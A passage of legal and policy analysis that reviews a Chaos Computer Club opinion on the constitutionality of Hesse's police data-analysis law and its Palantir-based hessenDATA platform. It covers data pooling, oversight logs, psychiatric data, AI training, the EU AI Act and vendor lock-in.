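Kurz wrote the fifteen-page opinion of 27 March 2026 with Stefan Leibfarth and Matthias Marx. They worked from the text of section 25a, parliamentary papers, press reports and Palantir's advertising, and do not mention inspecting hessenDATA themselves. Most of their arguments return to the objection that Hesse's law regulates who may use the software and on what occasion, but hardly regulates what the software does with the data.

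### Searches that affect everyone

Kurz and colleagues argue that the interference starts before any officer types in a name. By their account, the software builds a new database from the merged police records. It identifies connections between the entries, gives some more weight than others, and repeats this whenever the data changes. An officer's query then runs on the new database. Because every record shaped that database, they conclude that each query affects everyone whose data is on the platform.

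If a message from another police force mentions the car from the accident in Kassel, the software can connect that message to the witness overnight, although nobody has asked about her or the car. An officer who searches for the car months later only makes the connection visible.

*Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (Botta 2026) supports the first half of this argument. Botta argues that a permanent data pool that includes victims and witnesses is a serious interference even if nobody ever analyses it. Botta considers the pool alone enough to make such laws unconstitutional, because they set no threshold for adding data and no time limit for keeping it. Kurz and her co-authors acknowledge that Hesse's law has one such time limit, under which the police normally keep traffic data for two years.

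The second half, that every query affects everyone, is weaker. According to the first headnote of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's 2023 judgment, an analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose personal data it uses. Hesse can reply that a search for a number plate uses the few records containing that plate, and that every search engine prepares an index in advance. Botta notes that lawyers have so far argued almost entirely about the analysis rather than the merging of data, so a ruling on the pool itself would be new.

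It is also unclear how much the software works out by itself. The police witness who searched for "Amri" before the parliamentary committee had to confirm by hand which person the message referred to. Kurz and colleagues give no source for their claim that the software runs constant analysis in the background.

They also take the figure of about 15,000 uses a year as a sign that hessenDATA has become part of everyday police work. The number alone does not show this, because it comes to seven or eight uses a year for each of some 2,000 users, and Hesse's long list of crimes may cover most of them. Bavaria has twice as many inhabitants but uses VeRA far less often, which is stronger evidence for their view. Unless the two forces count uses very differently, Hesse's police turn to the software far more readily.

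### Two programs under one law

One hypothetical program searches for exact matches of names, phone numbers and number plates, and shows the officer the documents that contain them. Another has learned from old cases which patterns of contacts and journeys tend to come before a crime, and it ranks people by how closely they match those patterns. An officer starts both programs by hand.

Kurz and colleagues argue that section 25a would allow either kind of system, because terms such as "automated data analysis" and "linking" cover anything from a simple lookup to self-learning software. The law leaves open which data the software combines, how much weight each connection gets, and how similar two entries must be to count as a hit. The police and the vendor decide this when they configure, train and update the software. How deeply the state intrudes into people's lives therefore depends on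 technical choices that outsiders cannot see and that may change at short notice.

This is probably their strongest legal argument. The court required parliament to limit the methods itself, and it judges a law by everything it permits. The three authors reason the same way when they write that one can only assume the worst case.

Hesse's strongest argument is that no parliament can write weights and thresholds into a statute, and that the court allowed the administration to settle technical details. The law is also more specific than the opinion suggests. It requires reliable, non-discriminatory methods and reserves more complex analysis for more serious occasions, but it does not define "complex". Parliament could have excluded a whole kind of method, such as ranking people by how dangerous they seem, without specifying any weights. Until December 2024, it did something similar by requiring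 fixed rules.

### What the logs leave out

Palantir advertises a system for continuous updates, and according to Kurz and colleagues, its own staff install these updates at the police. A few lines of code can change what a program does, but the law does not make clear who decides, or by what criteria, whether an update is significant enough for the police to consult the data protection commissioner.

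The police have to log access to the platform, but not what happens to the data inside it. If the Kassel witness complained about a visit from detectives, the commissioner could find out who had searched and when, but might not be able to tell from the log which records had led the software to her. After several updates, it might also be impossible to repeat the search. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx therefore want a record of the data, software version and settings used in each analysis.

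Their main example is from Bavaria, where the Fraunhofer Institute SIT, which researches IT security, inspected the Palantir software in 2023 for 430,000 euros. Kurz and colleagues object that the institute saw one version at one time and could not say how often the software produces false hits. The institute's report is not public, and as far as they know, nobody has examined the source code in Hesse.

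The missing error rate is a serious gap, but reading the source code would not have filled it. Secure code can still produce many wrong connections, because errors also depend on the police's data and settings. To measure them, somebody would have to check a sample of real results by hand. If just one use in a hundred pointed to the wrong person, Hesse would have about 150 such cases a year. No figure has been published, so the true number could be higher or lower.

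The court did not decide in 2023 how much oversight such a law needs, so this part of the opinion addresses an open question. Hesse can point out that the judges expected data protection officers to work with spot checks, given the large number of analyses. But an officer can only check what the police have recorded. Nicklas (2026) adds in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that ministers have to answer to parliament for what their authorities do, and cannot do this properly if they do not know how the software works.

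### Clinics, social networks and seized phones

The amount and type of data are central to the court's test, and Kurz and colleagues find almost no limit on either. Officers may load any quantity of material they have saved from the internet. Social networks offer exports that a user can filter by place, keyword or group of people. Kurz and colleagues argue that section 25a itself would not prevent Hesse's police from importing data in bulk, though they do not show that the police do so. In 2022 the interior minister said that data from social networks required a court order.

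Seized phones can contain intimate messages, voice recordings and biometric data. Messages from other authorities can include information from the intelligence services or the federal migration office. Hesse has denied using data from the domestic intelligence services, but the law does not exclude it. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why parliaments make so little use of their power to choose the datasets, since the court explained in detail how careful choices could make the interference less severe.

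The most troubling example is the treatment of psychiatric patients' data. Hesse has changed its law on help for people with mental illness. If a clinic has held someone because they were a danger to others, it must now inform the police before releasing them and pass on whatever the police need to assess the risk. Kurz and her colleagues write that vague signs of a possible future danger are enough to trigger this duty. They fear that the information will enter hessenDATA and stigmatise the patients.

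The law imposes the duty to notify, but the claim that these notices could end up in hessenDATA is a plausible inference. If an officer enters the notice in the case management system, the platform can import it at the next synchronisation. The exclusion for "uninvolved" people would hardly protect a patient whom a clinic has reported as dangerous, because the police would presumably regard that patient as involved.

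Hesse can defend the notice itself, since police may need to know about a release to protect somebody the patient has threatened. But the responsible officers only need to read the message, not make it searchable alongside millions of other records. Kurz and her co-authors want the law to exclude all health data, which goes rather far, since taken literally it would cover every injury in an accident report. A ban on data from psychiatric clinics would be easier to apply and solve the problem they describe.

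### What AI adds

The December 2024 amendment allowed the use of AI in hessenDATA. Kurz and colleagues consider training a model on police records a separate interference. People have a right to have false data about them corrected or deleted, but a model that has learned from the data cannot fully "unlearn" it.

This is largely right about finished models. Developers can retrain a model from the beginning without a person's data, but this is expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model and do not guarantee that none of the data remains. The objection does not apply when a model searches a database it has not learned from, because the police can then delete the witness's entry in the usual way.

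It is unknown whether anyone has trained a model on Hesse's police data. Palantir says it sends staff to its customers to run and improve the software. The three authors infer that this work probably includes AI training, but they cite no document that confirms it. They also read the law's silence about training as unlimited permission. It could equally be read as no permission, because the German state needs a legal basis for each interference with basic rights. Berlin's police bill, by contrast, had a separate clause on training and testing AI, which Botta examined in *Gesetz zur Reform des Berliner Polizei- und Ordnungsrechts*.

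In a footnote, Kurz and colleagues rule out today's large language models because they consider the models' error rates too high, and their results too hard to reproduce and explain, for a law that demands reliable findings. This is too sweeping, because they give no error rates and a verdict on "today's" models goes out of date quickly. Much also depends on the task. If a model picks out number plates from thousands of reports and links each one to the sentence it came from, an officer can check the result in seconds. It is much harder to check a model's summary of why somebody seems suspicious.

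The opinion also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to question a computer's results less than a colleague's. A wrong connection may then lead straight to a house search or surveillance. The opinion presents no evidence of this from Hesse's police, but the state's safeguards do not really address the problem. Officers must explain why they start an analysis, but this does not help in judging the results.

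According to Kurz and colleagues, police stop members of minorities particularly often, so these people appear more often in the databases and the software finds more connections to them. Self-learning systems can make this imbalance worse. Hesse could rightly answer that a detective who searches the same files by hand inherits the same bias, and that software is in principle easier to test for it than a detective's intuition. But testers need to see how the software works, which Palantir treats as a trade secret. The court has not yet said what a law must contain to prevent discrimination.

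### The EU's AI Act

Kurz and colleagues classify hessenDATA as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act because its analyses affect so many people. The classification is probably right, but for a different reason. Pfeffer (2026), a law professor at Hamburg's police college, explains in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Niedersächsischen Polizei- und Ordnungsbehördengesetzes* that the classification depends on the purpose. Pfeffer refers to number 6 of the Act's Annex III, which covers profiling in criminal investigations and assessments of whether someone will offend. Police data analysis with AI regularly serves such purposes. Kurz and colleagues instead cite a "number 19 x", apparently by mistake.

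The classification also depends on whether the platform uses AI. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, points out that most automated systems in European policing rely on classical statistics. Palantir calls Gotham "AI-powered", and Hesse's governing parties wanted AI in hessenDATA, but neither fact shows which functions the police have switched on.

Kurz and her co-authors go too far when they count searches without a specific reason among the practices that the Act bans. Pfeffer reads the ban much more narrowly. The ban covers AI that predicts crimes solely from a person's profile or personality traits, but not AI that supports an officer's own assessment.

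Pfeffer gives the three authors more support on the question of responsibility. They complain that Hesse's law does not settle who must fulfil a provider's duties. Pfeffer argues that an authority takes over these duties when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, and gives "hessenDATA" as an example. The police would then have to manage risks, document the system, keep logs and ensure the quality of the training data, which would meet several of the opinion's demands.

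They will not have to do so soon. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU adopted an amendment on 29 June 2026, three months after the CCC sent its opinion. The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems already in use. For now, apart from its bans, the Act sets very few of the limits that Hesse's governing parties expected from it. Pfeffer also stresses that states may impose stricter conditions on high-risk AI, and that the German constitution remains the standard for judging their police powers.

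### Does hessenDATA predict crime?

The opinion does not mention predictive policing. Kurz has discussed Palantir more broadly in three talks with lawyers from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the first with Jürgen Bering in 2023 and the others with Franziska Görlitz at the CCC's congress in December 2025 and at re:publica in 2026. The GFF and the CCC said in their announcement for the congress that the public, legislators and supervisory authorities cannot see exactly how the software works. The re:publica talk also covered the software's use by American immigration officers, intelligence agencies and armed forces. That use is relevant to whether a German state should choose Palantir but has little bearing on whether section 25a is constitutional.

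The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) makes the argument about prediction most directly. Palantir advertises its software as offering a view into the future, and Hesse's law allows analysis long before a crime. GFF concludes that the state is moving towards predictive policing, though it acknowledges that Hesse's legislators deny this aim.

The known cases are consistent with Hesse's denial. Investigators started from a person or a crime when they searched for Amri's contacts and hunted for the cash machine bomber. A company advertises what it would like to sell, which may be more than Hesse uses. But in 2023 the judges gave little weight to assurances about practice, and the current section 25a does not clearly prohibit a program that rates how dangerous people are.

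According to Pfeffer, police powers depend on forecasts of danger, and software lets the police base these forecasts on many more facts than officers could gather by hand. The police may then meet the legal threshold more often, although no parliament has lowered it. This can happen even if the software makes no predictions itself.

### Leaving Palantir

Kurz and her colleagues believe that Hesse could hardly leave Palantir in the medium term. The platform uses proprietary formats, so a new supplier would find it hard to take over the data, and harder still to take over the connections and AI models built from it. The police would have to accept either high costs or a long period with fewer functions. Kurz and her colleagues cite a Swiss army assessment that working with Palantir was too risky, and they take the Hesse police's warning of a "large capability gap" as proof of dependence.

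The need behind that warning is real. Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, describe police forces with complicated IT systems that have grown over many years, and with growing pressure to analyse data faster. This makes a finished platform attractive, and the dependence follows from it. Hesse's licence is due to run out in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026), so the state may soon find out how dependent it is.

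Kurz and colleagues do not think a European supplier would solve the problem. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) agree in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* that it arises wherever the company is based. Germany's data protection authorities put more weight on location. In September 2025 they said that the police could normally secure sufficient control only with suppliers based in the European Economic Area and systems open enough to allow a switch.

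Dependence on a supplier does not by itself make a police law unconstitutional. But the authors' fear that an unlawful system might stay in operation is plausible, given that the court allowed Hesse a transition period in 2023.

Kurz and colleagues want the law to require independent, open-source software that the police can check and change themselves. Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner at the time of the 2022 hearing, makes a similar demand for open systems under independent control in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026). The 2023 judgment does not oblige Hesse to go this far. The judges asked for published rules, and a state could publish precise rules for proprietary software. Open code would make checks easier, but the police would still have to disclose their settings to supervisors. Kurz and colleagues also do not name an open system that could replace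 Gotham today.

Some of their other demands are also mainly for parliament. They want regular public reports, an independent evaluation, and an overall account of how much surveillance people in Germany are under. They also call for the state to delete any AI system already trained on police data and to notify the people concerned. Hesse would first have to disclose whether such a system exists.
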